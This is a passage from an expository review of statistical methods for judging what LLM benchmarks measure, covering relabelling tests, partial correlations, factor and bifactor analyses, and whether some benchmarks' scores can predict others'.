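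The multiple-choice part of SG-Bench is the only exception to this overlap. It is labeled a refusal benchmark but has no LLM judge, and it ranked models more like other multiple-choice benchmarks than like the other refusal benchmarks. The format could explain this, but so could the task. Picking the safer of two options is different from refusing a request, and a model might do the first well and the second badly. Separating the effect of the judge from the effect of refusing would require several reasoning benchmarks with an LLM judge and several more refusal benchmarks without one.

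### Testing whether a benchmark has the wrong label

Psychologists have long rejected tests for correlating too strongly with tests of something else. Campbell and Fiske's classic example is a 1930s test of social intelligence. Three of its parts correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31, and slightly more strongly, at 0.29 to 0.40, with parts of a test of general mental alertness that used different kinds of task. The data gave no reason to think social intelligence was a separate ability.

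Desai and colleagues turned this idea into a test for relabelling a benchmark. They average the absolute values of its correlations with benchmarks under a proposed new label, then subtract the same average for the other benchmarks under its current label. A correlation of −0.35 therefore counts as 0.35.

For example, suppose a bias benchmark correlates at 0.50, 0.45 and 0.40 with three reasoning benchmarks, and at 0.40, −0.35 and 0.15 with three other bias benchmarks. The average absolute correlations are 0.45 and 0.30, and the statistic is the difference, 0.15. A positive difference favours the new label, reasoning.

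The main case is BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. In one of them, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A model might choose John because of a stereotype about men or because it reasons badly about what the passage supports.

BBQ has an accuracy score and a separate bias score, and companies usually report the accuracy score. BBQ was the only bias measure in the release documents for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. For the accuracy score, the relabelling statistic was 0.15 in favour of reasoning (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). The statistic was also positive for older models (0.12) and newer models (0.18) separately.

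Desai and colleagues chose this hypothesis before looking at their own results. In the earlier study by Burnell and colleagues, BBQ had one of the highest loadings on the reasoning factor, about 1.0. That study was small, but it used almost entirely different models, so the agreement between the two studies is some evidence for the hypothesis.

It is less clear that BBQ accuracy measures reasoning in particular. Reasoning and knowledge benchmarks rank models almost alike, so a benchmark that correlates with one will usually correlate with the other. Bias benchmarks also agree so little with each other that any one that improves with general ability would probably correlate more with reasoning benchmarks than with the other bias benchmarks. The safer conclusion is that BBQ accuracy follows general capability more than other measures of bias.

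The score also combines two kinds of question. In the ambiguous half, as in the gym example, the right answer is always that the passage doesn't give enough information. In the other half, the passage adds the information needed to answer, and the model only has to read it correctly. Ren and colleagues found that results on the ambiguous half correlated at −0.37 with capability, and results on the other half at 0.77. The link with reasoning would therefore come from the questions that the passage answers.

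Results may be different for newer models. Desai and colleagues dropped separate accuracy scores for gender and race on the clear half because the better models' scores were too close together. If scores on the rest of that half are also too close, the ambiguous questions now affect the ranking more. Running the relabelling test on each half separately would show which half is responsible for the ranking.

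High accuracy on the ambiguous half doesn't prove fairness either. *BBQ* (2021), which introduced the benchmark, reports that a small model, RoBERTa-Base, did better than the others on most of these questions because it chose "unknown" more often whatever the passage said. It did much worse than the others when the passage gave the answer.

Desai and colleagues also tested the fairness part of DecodingTrust, in which a model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 from details such as age, education, race and gender, and the score depends on how much the predictions differ between groups. The relabelling statistic was 0.14 in favour of knowledge. This doesn't make it a knowledge test, because its correlations with knowledge benchmarks are negative, which the statistic hides by using absolute values. Models that score higher on knowledge benchmarks tend to get worse fairness scores,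 possibly because they have learned more about real differences in income and use this in their predictions. The statistical evidence is also weaker than for BBQ, since Desai and colleagues chose this hypothesis after seeing the correlations in the same data.

OR-Bench was chosen as a contrasting case to check that the test doesn't always favour a new label. It kept its over-refusal label because its statistics for reasoning, knowledge and comprehension were the large negative gaps mentioned earlier (−0.62 to −0.52). With only half of the models, the largest of the three was still negative (−0.38 for older models and −0.36 for newer ones), but the confidence intervals included zero.

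This was an easy test to pass. Only two other over-refusal benchmarks remained in the analysis, XSTest and its Singaporean counterpart SGXSTest. Both also consist of harmless requests that sound dangerous, and the same LLM judge graded all three. The three benchmarks therefore share a construct and a method, and pairs that share both should have the highest correlations in Campbell and Fiske's matrix.

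## What remains when general capability is taken out?

If two benchmarks agree mainly because some models are better at nearly everything, subtracting general capability from both should show what else they have in common. A partial correlation does this with three numbers: the correlation between the two benchmarks (r₁₂) and each benchmark's correlation with an index of general capability (r₁g and r₂g). The formula is

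partial r = (r₁₂ − r₁g r₂g) / √((1 − r₁g²)(1 − r₂g²)).

As with the loadings earlier, the product r₁g r₂g is the correlation that general capability alone would produce. The numerator subtracts this product from the observed correlation, and the denominator rescales the result because removing general capability leaves only part of each benchmark's variance.

Suppose both benchmarks correlate with the index at 0.90, the median for Epoch AI's benchmarks. The product of the two correlations is then 0.81, and the denominator is 1 − 0.81, or 0.19.

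| Correlation between the benchmarks | Left over | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.77 | −0.04 | −0.21 |
| 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0.04 | +0.21 |

In the pair correlated at 0.85, a model that scores higher on one benchmark than its general capability predicts tends to do so on the other too, while in the pair correlated at 0.77, it tends to score lower than predicted on the other. A correlation matrix would hide this difference because all three pairs would appear to agree closely.

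The calculation also magnifies small errors. With an observed correlation of 0.81 between the two benchmarks, the partial correlation is zero if both correlate with the index at 0.90, but −0.24 if they do so at 0.92 and +0.16 at 0.88. Even with a perfect index, it takes about 90 unrelated models to distinguish a partial correlation of 0.21 from zero at the usual 95% level.

### How the subtraction can mislead

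When general capability is removed from benchmark scores, noise makes up a much larger share of the remaining variance than it did of the original. Suppose a benchmark has a reliability of 0.85, so that 15% of its variance is noise, and general capability accounts for another 81%. That leaves 4% for any more specific ability, so noise makes up 0.15/0.19, or 79%, of the remaining variance.

Two such benchmarks could measure exactly the same thing and still correlate at only 0.85, because their scores are noisy. Their partial correlation would then be 0.21, the same as in the last row of the table. So a partial correlation of 0.21 could mean either that two benchmarks share a little beyond general capability or that they measure the same thing with noise. With a reliability of 0.95, two equivalent benchmarks would have a partial correlation of 0.74, and 0.21 would be clearly low.

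An index that includes the two benchmarks causes a different problem. If the index is the average of five benchmarks that all correlate equally, the partial correlation between any two is −0.25, whatever they measure, because a model that is above its own average on one benchmark has to be below it on others. With k benchmarks it is −1/(k − 1), so the effect shrinks to about −0.07 with 15. Calculating the index without the two benchmarks avoids this.

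An imprecise index creates the opposite error. Suppose two benchmarks each correlate at 0.90 with true general capability and share nothing else, but the index correlates with general capability at only 0.95. Each benchmark then correlates with the index at 0.855, and the partial correlation between the benchmarks, controlling for the index, is +0.29 instead of zero. Controlling for the index leaves some general capability in both sets of scores, and this remainder looks like a more specific connection.

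### Subtracting model size

The effect of model size is easier to subtract from scores than that of general capability, because developers of open models publish their models' sizes. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ryan Kearns subtracted the effect of size from the scores of 4,395 models from Hugging Face's leaderboard on 19 subtasks of BBH. The subtasks range from detecting sarcasm to keeping track of objects that change places.

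The 19 subtasks have an average Spearman correlation of 0.64. Two that involve recalling details from a list, Penguins in a Table and Reasoning about Colored Objects, correlate at 0.93. Sports Understanding and Web of Lies correlate at only 0.11.

For each subtask, Kearns fitted a curve that predicts a model's score from its size:

score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−α(log n − β))).

Here n is the number of parameters, c is the score expected from guessing, β sets where the curve rises, and α sets how steeply it rises. Kearns then subtracted each predicted score from the actual one and correlated the remainders, a procedure known as residualising. Model size explained between 12% (Web of Lies) and 52% (Ruin Names) of the variation in scores. The average correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and a few correlations became slightly negative.

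If model size accounts for 31% of the variance in each of two subtasks, the partial correlation formula reduces a correlation of 0.64 between them to (0.64 − 0.31)/(1 − 0.31), or 0.48. Most of the agreement remains after adjusting for size, but it could still come from general capability, because two models of the same size can differ greatly in overall ability if one developer used better data or trained for longer.

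### Splitting scores into several factors

A partial correlation removes one known quantity from two benchmarks, whereas factor analysis has to estimate the quantities from the scores themselves. With two factors, the standardised score on a benchmark is

z = λ₁f₁ + λ₂f₂ + e,

where f₁ and f₂ are a model's levels on the factors, λ₁ and λ₂ are the benchmark's loadings, and e is the part specific to that benchmark, including noise. If the factors are uncorrelated, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings on the first factor plus the product of their loadings on the second. The analysis then has four steps:

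1. Choose a number of factors.
2. Find the loadings that come closest to reproducing the observed correlations.
3. Rotate the factors, usually so that each benchmark loads strongly on as few as possible.
4. Name each factor after the benchmarks that load most strongly on it.

Principal component analysis does not separate the variance that benchmarks share from the variance specific to each one, so its components also include noise from individual benchmarks. This matters most for the smaller dimensions, which are what remain after general capability is removed.

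Rotation can make a general factor disappear without changing how well the analysis fits. Here are two invented solutions for the same four benchmarks:

| | General factor | Contrast factor | "Coding" factor | "Science" factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of two coding benchmarks | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Each of two science benchmarks | 0.80 | −0.30 | 0.35 | 0.78 |

The general and contrast factors give a correlation of 0.64 + 0.09, or 0.73, between the two coding benchmarks, and 0.64 − 0.09, or 0.55, between a coding and a science benchmark. The coding and science factors give the same correlations, so one researcher could report a general factor that accounts for 88% of the shared variance while another reports two separate abilities that each account for half. *One Capability or Many?* warns that varimax, a popular rotation that keeps the factors uncorrelated, spreads general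 variance across all of them.

### How many factors are there?

Researchers usually use eigenvalues, which measure how much variance each component explains, to help choose the number of factors. In a table of correlations, the eigenvalues add up to the number of benchmarks, so a component with an eigenvalue of 2 explains as much variance as two benchmarks contribute. Kaiser's rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, but chance alone pushes some eigenvalues above 1, especially when there are few models.

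Parallel analysis corrects for this. The researcher generates thousands of random tables with the same numbers of models and benchmarks as the real data, calculates their eigenvalues, and sets the threshold for each rank at the value that only 5% of the random tables exceed. In the data for *One Capability or Many?*, the largest eigenvalue, 9.53, is above its threshold of 1.79, but the second, 0.91, is below its threshold of 1.57, so the analysis keeps one factor.

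The two rules can give different results for the same data. Krakauer reports a second eigenvalue of 1.49 for six benchmarks and nine models. Kaiser's rule would keep a second factor, but parallel analysis would not, because its threshold for these data is 1.92.

Different versions of parallel analysis can also give different results. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applied several rules for choosing the number of factors to eight measures. One version of parallel analysis kept three factors and another kept two. The comparative fit index (CFI), a common measure of fit, also supported three, but RMSEA, another measure of fit, did not reach its usual standard with any number of factors. The paper treats only the conclusion that there are at least two factors as robust.

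There can be several factors even when the first is large. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explains almost 70% of the variance, but up to three pass parallel analysis. Using two factors, or more than three, sometimes predicted scores better than using three, so the best number for prediction may differ from the number that passes a statistical test.

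*From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) reports the most factors, eight, from testing 60 models on 44 tasks. The study used Kaiser's rule and also required the factors together to explain 85% of the variance.

| Source | Models | Benchmarks or tasks | Rule | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| Krakauer | 9 | 6 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
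| Krakauer | 9 | 6 | Kaiser's rule | At least 2 |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Parallel analysis | 3 |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Parallel analysis | 5 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser's rule and 85% of variance | 8 |

The models and tasks differ between the studies, so the rule doesn't account for all the variation. More varied tasks can reveal more factors. A larger sample of models can too, because chance patterns shrink as the sample grows, and a weak factor can then pass parallel analysis. This may be why Kearns found five factors within a single benchmark. After Kearns subtracted the effect of model size, the number rose to six, although the sixth barely passed. The largest factor's eigenvalue fell by only a fifth, from 11.70 to 9.34, so subtracting size weakened the dominant factor but didn't remove it.

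The three factors from 2023 also overlap. Kearns notes that the comprehension factor correlated at 0.43 with language modelling and at 0.51 with reasoning, and Burnell and colleagues report that all three factors correlated with model size. One could describe the same data as three abilities or as one general ability with three branches.

### What the eight factors contain

Kaiser's rule, which keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, is a weak test for a table with only 60 models and 44 tasks. Random numbers in a table of that shape would typically produce well over a dozen such eigenvalues. That count doesn't estimate how many of the eight factors are spurious, because real scores leave less variance for minor components than random numbers do.

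Maimon and colleagues checked how stable the eight-factor solution is. With six or seven factors, some of the eight merged or disappeared. With nine or ten, the extra factors were redundant and the original eight changed little. Removing 30% of the models also made little difference. Eight factors therefore seem to be a reasonable summary of these scores, but Maimon and colleagues don't claim eight is the one correct number of skills.

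The factors often don't match what the tasks appear to test. MRPC and QNLI both come from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. MRPC, which asks whether two sentences mean the same thing, loads on a factor for general language understanding, but QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, loads on a factor with BBQ and MMLU. Conversely, the mathematics benchmark MATH shares a factor with SQuALity, a test of summarising long stories. Maimon and colleagues suggest that both require exactness.

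Exactness may explain this factor, but that explanation came after the loadings were known, and almost any two tasks have something in common. The loadings are also uneven. SQuALity has a loading of 0.78, but MATH has only 0.49, so the factor accounts for about a quarter of the variance in MATH scores. The factor for social and ethical judgment is weaker still, with a highest loading of 0.38, which corresponds to 14% of one task's variance.

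Scoring methods may explain some of the groups. A language model graded the tasks with free-text answers, while standard metrics scored the classification tasks. The factor for general language understanding consists mostly of classification tasks, and the factor for long documents consists largely of tasks with free-text answers. The two factors could therefore reflect different abilities or different ways of scoring. Campbell and Fiske's design addresses this problem.

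### Is the general factor just model size?

Kearns argues that the general factor in earlier studies was mostly a stand-in for model size. To test this, Kearns built a structured capabilities model, a form of factor analysis in which model size predicts the factors and the factors predict the scores. Before the analysis, Kearns transformed the scores to account for how they level off near the top and bottom of the scale.

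In an ordinary factor analysis of the untransformed scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was illusory and that including model size revealed this.

The results don't support this explanation. Kearns also analyzed the transformed scores without including model size, and the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, so almost all of the change came with the transformation. The dominant factor in the ordinary analysis also can't be only a stand-in for size, since size explained just 47% of its variance. And because Kearns's method lets the factors correlate, some general ability could remain in those correlations even when no single factor dominates.

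The fit statistics are mixed. AIC and BIC, which reward accuracy but penalise complexity, favoured the version with model size, while CFI and RMSEA slightly favoured the version without it. Including size helps to predict scores, but it also adds relationships that the factors don't account for perfectly.

Kearns then tested whether the factors could predict scores on a new subtask:

1. Leave out one of the 19 subtasks and estimate each model's capabilities from the other 18.
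2. Use the lowest 80% of scores on the missing subtask to learn how it depends on those capabilities.
3. Predict the highest 20% of scores and measure the average squared error.
4. Repeat for every subtask.

The average error was 1.156 for the structured model, 1.473 for a method based on principal components, and 3.561 for model size alone. Several capabilities together clearly predict performance better than size alone. The structured model's advantage over principal components is much less certain. It did better on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but a fair coin would land heads at least 12 times in 19 tosses about 18% of the time. One subtask, Temporal Sequences, accounts for about 70% of the difference in average error between these two methods. Kearns's own test found no statistically significant difference between them (p = 0.637).

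### A general factor plus one factor per benchmark

A bifactor model keeps the general factor and adds a separate factor for each benchmark. Every answer depends on the tested model's general ability, its ability specific to that benchmark, and the question. The specific factors are uncorrelated with the general one, so each contains only what its benchmark's questions share beyond general ability.

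Suppose every question loads 0.6 on the general factor and 0.3 on its benchmark's specific factor. Two questions from different benchmarks will correlate at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and two from the same benchmark at 0.36 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.45. The bifactor model estimates the specific factor from that extra 0.09.

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared this structure with five others. They used answers from more than 4,000 models to the six benchmarks on Hugging Face's leaderboard: IFEval, BBH, GPQA, MuSR, MMLU-Pro and the hardest problems in MATH. The benchmarks together contain more than 20,000 questions, so the researchers drew a small random sample from each, fitted all six structures, and repeated this 400 times.

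| Structure | What it assumes | CFI | RMSEA | Held-out AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | Six unrelated abilities, one per benchmark | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| One general factor | A single ability behind every answer | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.87 |
| Hierarchical | A general ability that acts through six benchmark abilities | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.89 |
| Correlated factors | Six distinct but related abilities | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
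| Bifactor | A general ability and six unrelated specific ones | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.91 |
| Correlated bifactor | The same, but the specific abilities can correlate | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.58 |

CFI measures how much better a structure reproduces the correlations than a model that assumes there are none, and RMSEA measures the remaining error. Researchers usually look for a CFI of at least 0.95 and an RMSEA of 0.06 or less. The held-out AUC measures how well each structure predicts answers that Hardy and colleagues had set aside; guessing would score 0.5.

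Hardy and colleagues prefer the bifactor model because it fits fairly well and predicts best. It meets the usual standard for RMSEA but falls well short on CFI. They point out that researchers developed these standards for samples of a few hundred, and that in a sample of thousands of models, trivial errors can look serious.

The predictions are less decisive than they first appear. The independent-factors model predicts almost as well as the bifactor model (AUC 0.90 against 0.91), although it assumes that ability on one benchmark is unrelated to ability on another. This is probably because a language model's other answers on MATH are already a good guide to how it will do on the next MATH problem. The correlated-factors model's low AUC may come from how it was estimated rather than from the idea that abilities are related, since the hierarchical model is a more restricted version of it with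 nearly the same fit, yet predicts far better.

Hardy and colleagues shuffled the questions among the benchmarks and refitted the structures to test how much the benchmark labels matter. In a separate set of averages, CFI was 0.760 for one general factor, 0.843 for the bifactor model, and about 0.797 for the bifactor model with shuffled labels. Nearly half of the bifactor model's improvement over a single factor therefore came from having more factors to adjust, and the rest came from grouping the questions by benchmark.

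### What the specific factors leave unexplained

If the factors explained everything that questions have in common, the remaining errors would be unrelated. Even with the best-fitting structures, Hardy and colleagues found persistent links between these errors, including across benchmarks. This could happen if some models are bad at following a particular answer format. They would miss questions that require it in both GPQA and BBH, and scores on the two benchmarks would agree for a reason that has little to do with science or reasoning.

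The specific factors are also hard to measure. For models that Hardy and colleagues had set aside, the general factor had a reliability of 0.85. The specific factors for IFEval and MATH reached 0.68 and 0.62, but those for MMLU-Pro, GPQA, MuSR and BBH reached only 0.25 to 0.29. Two identical specific abilities measured with reliabilities of 0.29 and 0.25 would appear to correlate at only about 0.27. A low residual correlation is therefore weak evidence that two benchmarks measure different abilities, although complete benchmarks should be more reliable than the small samples of questions used here.

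What remains also depends on which general score is removed. Hardy and colleagues ranked the models by the general factor after adjusting for differences such as size and type of training. This ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.86 with the ordinary leaderboard. About 90% of the models in the leaderboard's top 10% stayed there, but only one of the roughly 40 models in its top 1% stayed in the top 1%. Subtracting the leaderboard average could therefore leave quite different remainders from subtracting the general factor for the strongest models, which are usually the ones people want to compare. Bifactor models also tend to exaggerate the general factor in data from people, and Hardy and colleagues say nobody has studied whether this is true for language models.

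### Different responses to size and training

Two benchmarks measure different things if a change to the models affects one more than the other when general ability is held constant. Hardy and colleagues estimated how each factor varies with model size and with the type of training listed on the leaderboard. The estimates below are on each factor's own scale, and those for size show the effect of a tenfold increase in parameters.

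| Factor | Larger size | Instruction tuning or a chat template |
|---|---|---|
| General | +1.05 | −0.22 |
| MMLU-Pro | +0.52 | +0.08 |
| MATH | +0.13 | +0.29 |
| GPQA | +0.07 | −0.66 |
| MuSR | +0.04 | −1.03 |
| BBH | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| IFEval | −0.08 | +1.82 |

The clearest contrast is between IFEval and MuSR. Some models have been trained on examples of following instructions (instruction tuning) or use a chat template, which formats text as a conversation. Once general ability is accounted for, these models do much better on IFEval but worse on MuSR. Hardy and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may weaken the flexible reasoning that MuSR requires.

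The estimate for IFEval is very stable across samples of questions (0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1), but the one for MuSR is much less stable (0.47). The leaderboard also has a separate label for chat models, whose estimated effects go in the opposite direction (−0.84 on IFEval and +0.52 on MuSR). For a model with both labels, the combined effects are +0.98 and −0.51, so the contrast is smaller but remains. These are comparisons between different models, which may differ in ways the leaderboard doesn't record. The chat format could also make MuSR's multiple-choice questions harder to answer without affecting the ability to reason.

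This kind of contrast could help explain why MATH and MuSR correlated positively in Sha and Zhao's full sample but negatively in their smaller one. If the smaller sample had a different mix of tuned and untuned models, the correlation could change even though the questions stayed the same.

The evidence for opposite effects of size is much weaker. Hardy and colleagues write that the MuSR factor declines slightly as models get larger, but their table gives a small positive effect (+0.04) with a stability of only 0.07. The data don't show a clear effect in either direction. Apart from the general factor, only MMLU-Pro is substantially related to size.

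Adjusting for model size can remove a real ability along with general capability. Larger models do better on MMLU-Pro than their general ability predicts, perhaps because they can store more facts. Subtracting the effect of size from two knowledge benchmarks therefore also removes part of the knowledge that both measure. The benchmarks could then correlate weakly even if they measure the same thing.

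## Can one benchmark's scores stand in for another's?

Some benchmarks are slow and expensive to run, especially those in which AI agents work through long tasks, so people would like to skip them and rely on scores they already have from other benchmarks. Whether that works depends on what they want the scores for.

A buyer may just want to know how a few existing models would rank on a benchmark that nobody has run on all of them. A substitute benchmark then only needs to rank those models in the same order, whatever the reason the two agree.

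To predict a new model's score on one benchmark from its score on another, the relationship between the benchmarks has to hold for a model that wasn't used to estimate it. The size of the score also matters, not only the order of the models. *One Capability or Many?*, by Louis Yiven Zhu, gives an example from a price index for AI services based on benchmark scores. Removing the benchmarks suspected of contamination barely changed the ranking of models (a rank correlation of 0.998), but it changed the index by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6.

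One benchmark can accurately predict another's scores without measuring the same ability. In Zhu's data, models' release dates and sizes, neither of which is an ability, predict 46% of the variance in scores on work-related benchmarks. A claim that two benchmarks measure the same ability also needs convergent and discriminant evidence.

### Twelve benchmarks from one leaderboard

Zhu used the 6 July 2026 leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, which runs every model itself under the same conditions. Four of the benchmarks are "economic", meaning they imitate paid work. In GDPval, judges compare pairs of models' answers to professional tasks. Terminal-Bench v2.1 tests command-line work, τ³-Banking tests banking procedures, and τ²-Bench tests whether an agent can use software tools while talking to a simulated customer. The other eight cover science, expert knowledge, coding, physics, long documents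 and following instructions.

The leaderboard listed 548 configurations, each a single model at one reasoning setting. Of these, 421 had scores on enough benchmarks to stay in the study. But Artificial Analysis had run three of the economic benchmarks on only 112 to 121 configurations each, so just 96 had all 12 scores. The main results come from those 96 and may not apply to other models.

Zhu set four hypotheses and their thresholds before the analysis. The second had two parts.

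| Hypothesis | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One factor dominates | Over 50% of shared variance | 74.5%, met |
| The dominant factor follows release date | R² of at least 0.30, the highest of any factor | 0.505, met |
| Adjusting for release date weakens it | Share falls by at least 15 points | 14.9 points, not met |
| Economic benchmarks form their own factor after the adjustment | Parallel analysis keeps a factor on which all four load at least 0.40, above their other loadings | No such factor, not met |
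| Several factors predict economic scores better than one index | Interval excludes zero and most of the four benchmarks improve | Met with linear methods |

The evidence that the plan came first is reasonable but not strong. Zhu's file records show that the plan existed 59 minutes before the leaderboard data was captured, but Zhu deposited it publicly only afterwards. The study also departs from the plan in several ways, all of which Zhu lists. Most importantly, it counts configurations instead of distinct models, and it uses three factors for some results although parallel analysis supports only one.

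### Adjusting for release date

Zhu subtracted the effect of release date much as Kearns subtracted the effect of model size, but with a straight line for each benchmark,

z = β₀ + β₁d + r,

where z is a model's standardised score, d is its release date, and r is the remainder. A second factor analysis then used only the remainders, which show whether a model did better or worse than expected for its date.

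The average correlation between two benchmarks in these data is 0.79. If release date explained half the variance in each benchmark, their partial correlation after controlling for release date would be (0.79 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.58, and much of the agreement would therefore remain. Controlling for release date also removes real improvement in models over time.

Parallel analysis still kept only one factor after the adjustment, so the economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. Their scores correlated with those of the academic benchmarks almost as strongly as with one another.

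The dominant factor's share of the shared variance fell by 14.9 points, from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the data are compatible with no drop or with one twice as large as the estimate. The estimate's narrow miss of the 15-point threshold therefore means little, especially since Zhu had based the threshold on a misreading of Kearns's results.

The share is not very stable. With a single factor it would be 100% by definition, so Zhu calculated it from the three-factor analysis. Keeping only one configuration of each model reduced the sample from 96 to 89 and raised the share from 74.5% to 90.2%. The drop after adjusting for date became 24.1 points, which would have passed. Since removing seven rows changed the results this much, the exact percentages deserve little weight. The finding that one dimension dominates is much safer, because the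 first principal component accounts for 79.4% of all the variance and doesn't depend on the number of factors.

The three-factor analysis placed all four economic benchmarks on the same factor, with loadings from 0.50 for τ²-Bench to 1.01 for Terminal-Bench v2.1 (loadings can exceed 1 when factors correlate). But a harder version of Terminal-Bench, which Zhu had classed as scientific coding, also loaded on it at 0.82. AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test that penalises made-up answers, loaded at 0.69, higher than two of the four economic benchmarks. These two loadings make "economic" a doubtful name for the factor, even if the factor is real.

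### Predicting a benchmark from the others

Zhu's other test asks how well the remaining benchmarks predict one that the analysis leaves out. With GDPval as the target, it works as follows:

1. Remove the GDPval scores from the table, leaving 11 benchmarks.
2. Divide the 96 configurations into five groups and set one group aside.
3. Standardise the scores of the other four groups (about 77 configurations) and run a factor analysis on them. This produces weights that turn any model's 11 scores into three factor scores.
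4. Use the same 77 configurations to learn a formula that predicts GDPval from the factor scores.
5. Apply the weights and the formula to the group set aside, and compare the predictions with the real GDPval scores.
6. Set each of the other groups aside in turn, so that every configuration gets one prediction.

Zhu's main results use ridge regression, which fits a linear formula but penalises large coefficients so that it fits noise less closely. Zhu then repeated the procedure with a simpler predictor, the average of the 11 standardised scores, and compared the two methods' squared errors.

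The factor analysis has to be rerun each time a different group is set aside. If it used all 96 configurations, those set aside would help determine the weights later used to predict their scores. For example, including a model with a very unusual mix of strengths might bend a factor towards that mix, and the prediction would look better than it would for an unseen model. Including GDPval in the factor analysis would be worse, because the factor scores would then be partly computed from the GDPval scores they are used to predict.

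This table shows the average results for the four economic benchmarks. R² is the share of variance predicted, and the typical error is in standard deviations.

| Predictors | R² | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Release timing and scale | 0.459 | 0.741 |
| Average of the other benchmarks | 0.771 | 0.474 |
| First factor only | 0.110 | 0.950 |
| Three factors | 0.808 | 0.433 |
| Three factors and model characteristics | 0.800 | 0.438 |

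The three factors reduce the mean squared error by 0.037, or about a sixth, compared with the simple average (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). The reduction is almost the same for the 89 distinct models (0.038). The improvement is clear for three of the four economic benchmarks, but the interval for τ²-Bench includes zero.

The first factor predicts very badly even though one dimension dominates the scores, probably because of how Zhu calculated the factor scores. When factors correlate, the method removes from each factor's score much of what that factor shares with the others. A formula that combines all three scores can recover general capability, but the first score alone is missing most of it. One passage in the paper names the first factor as the baseline for the main comparison, but the published figures use the simple average, which is much harder to beat.

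The bad first-factor score also leaves open whether the improvement requires a second ability. The simple average gives every benchmark the same weight, including noisy ones, so a single general score that gave noisy benchmarks less weight might also beat it. As Zhu increased the number of factors from two to five, the improvement grew from 0.021 to 0.059, which does suggest that the extra dimensions help. Running the same procedure with one factor would show how much of the gain comes from better weighting.

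### The result depends on the prediction method

Elastic net, another linear method, gave nearly the same improvement as ridge regression (0.036). But with two methods based on decision trees, the three factors did worse than the simple average on all four economic benchmarks. The mean squared error rose by 0.23 with random forests and by 0.18 with gradient boosting.

A decision tree splits models into groups using one predictor at a time, such as whether a factor score is above 0.5, and predicts the mean for each group. This suits the simple average, which puts general capability into one number. With three factors, general capability is spread across the predictors, so the tree must approximate their sum in steps, with only about 77 examples to learn from.

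The tree methods therefore don't prove that the factors contain no extra information. They also predicted less accurately than ridge regression when all the methods used the simple average. But Zhu's plan did not specify a method, and whether the last hypothesis succeeds depends on which one is used. The results support the narrower claim that a linear formula can use the extra factors in a sample of this size.

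### Why the two tests disagree

Parallel analysis found one factor, yet three factors predicted scores better than a single average did. Both results can be right, because parallel analysis counts only dimensions large enough to stand out from chance, while much smaller ones can improve prediction.

An extended version of the previous section's invented example has six coding benchmarks and six science benchmarks. Two benchmarks of the same kind correlate at 0.73, and two of different kinds correlate at 0.55. The benchmarks have two real dimensions, with eigenvalues of 7.95 and 1.35. With 96 models, the eigenvalue threshold for a second factor is 1.57, so parallel analysis would usually keep only one. With a thousand models, the threshold would be roughly 1.2, and parallel analysis would usually keep both.

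Suppose we want to predict scores on one of the coding benchmarks. The average of the other 11 benchmarks explains 60% of the variance in those scores. If we instead use the average of the other five coding benchmarks and the average of the six science benchmarks as two separate predictors, they explain 68%. The second dimension improves the prediction even though parallel analysis would probably discard it.

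In Zhu's data, the second eigenvalue is only 0.91, but all the eigenvalues after the first add up to just 2.47. The second dimension therefore accounts for more than a third of the variance that the first leaves unexplained. Parallel analysis is especially strict about second factors because it compares them with random data, in which no dominant factor has already accounted for most of the variance.

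The predictive result doesn't show that economic benchmarks are special. The three factors also predicted seven of the eight other benchmarks better than the simple average did, and the mean improvement across all eight was 0.048, slightly more than for the economic ones. Zhu did not calculate intervals for these eight. Most likely, the whole set of benchmarks has some structure beyond general capability, and the economic benchmarks share it.

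### The related benchmarks that stayed in

When Zhu predicted GDPval scores, the predictors still included the other three economic benchmarks. The test therefore shows how well one can predict a missing score after running all the other benchmarks, but not whether academic benchmarks alone could replace the economic ones.

Zhu acknowledges that withholding all four economic benchmarks at once would be a sharper test, but did not run it. If the academic benchmarks still predicted about 80% of the variance, they would be good substitutes for the economic ones when testing models like these. If the figure fell to 60% while the economic benchmarks still predicted one another well, that would suggest the economic benchmarks share something the academic ones lack. The harder version of Terminal-Bench should be withheld too, because it closely resembles one of the targets. Even then, some of the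 unexplained variance would be noise rather than a separate ability.

### Using the predictions

With a typical error of 0.433 standard deviations, predicted scores can separate models that are far apart. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, a model with a predicted lead of one standard deviation will actually be ahead about 95% of the time. With a predicted lead of 0.3 standard deviations, it will be ahead only about 69% of the time, so comparing close competitors still requires running the actual benchmark.

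A model's actual score can also be far from its predicted score. GDPval was the easiest economic benchmark to predict, with an R² of 0.88, yet a version of Grok 4.3 that answers without step-by-step reasoning scored 1.14 standard deviations higher than predicted. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Llama 4 Maverick were among the models that scored well below their predictions.

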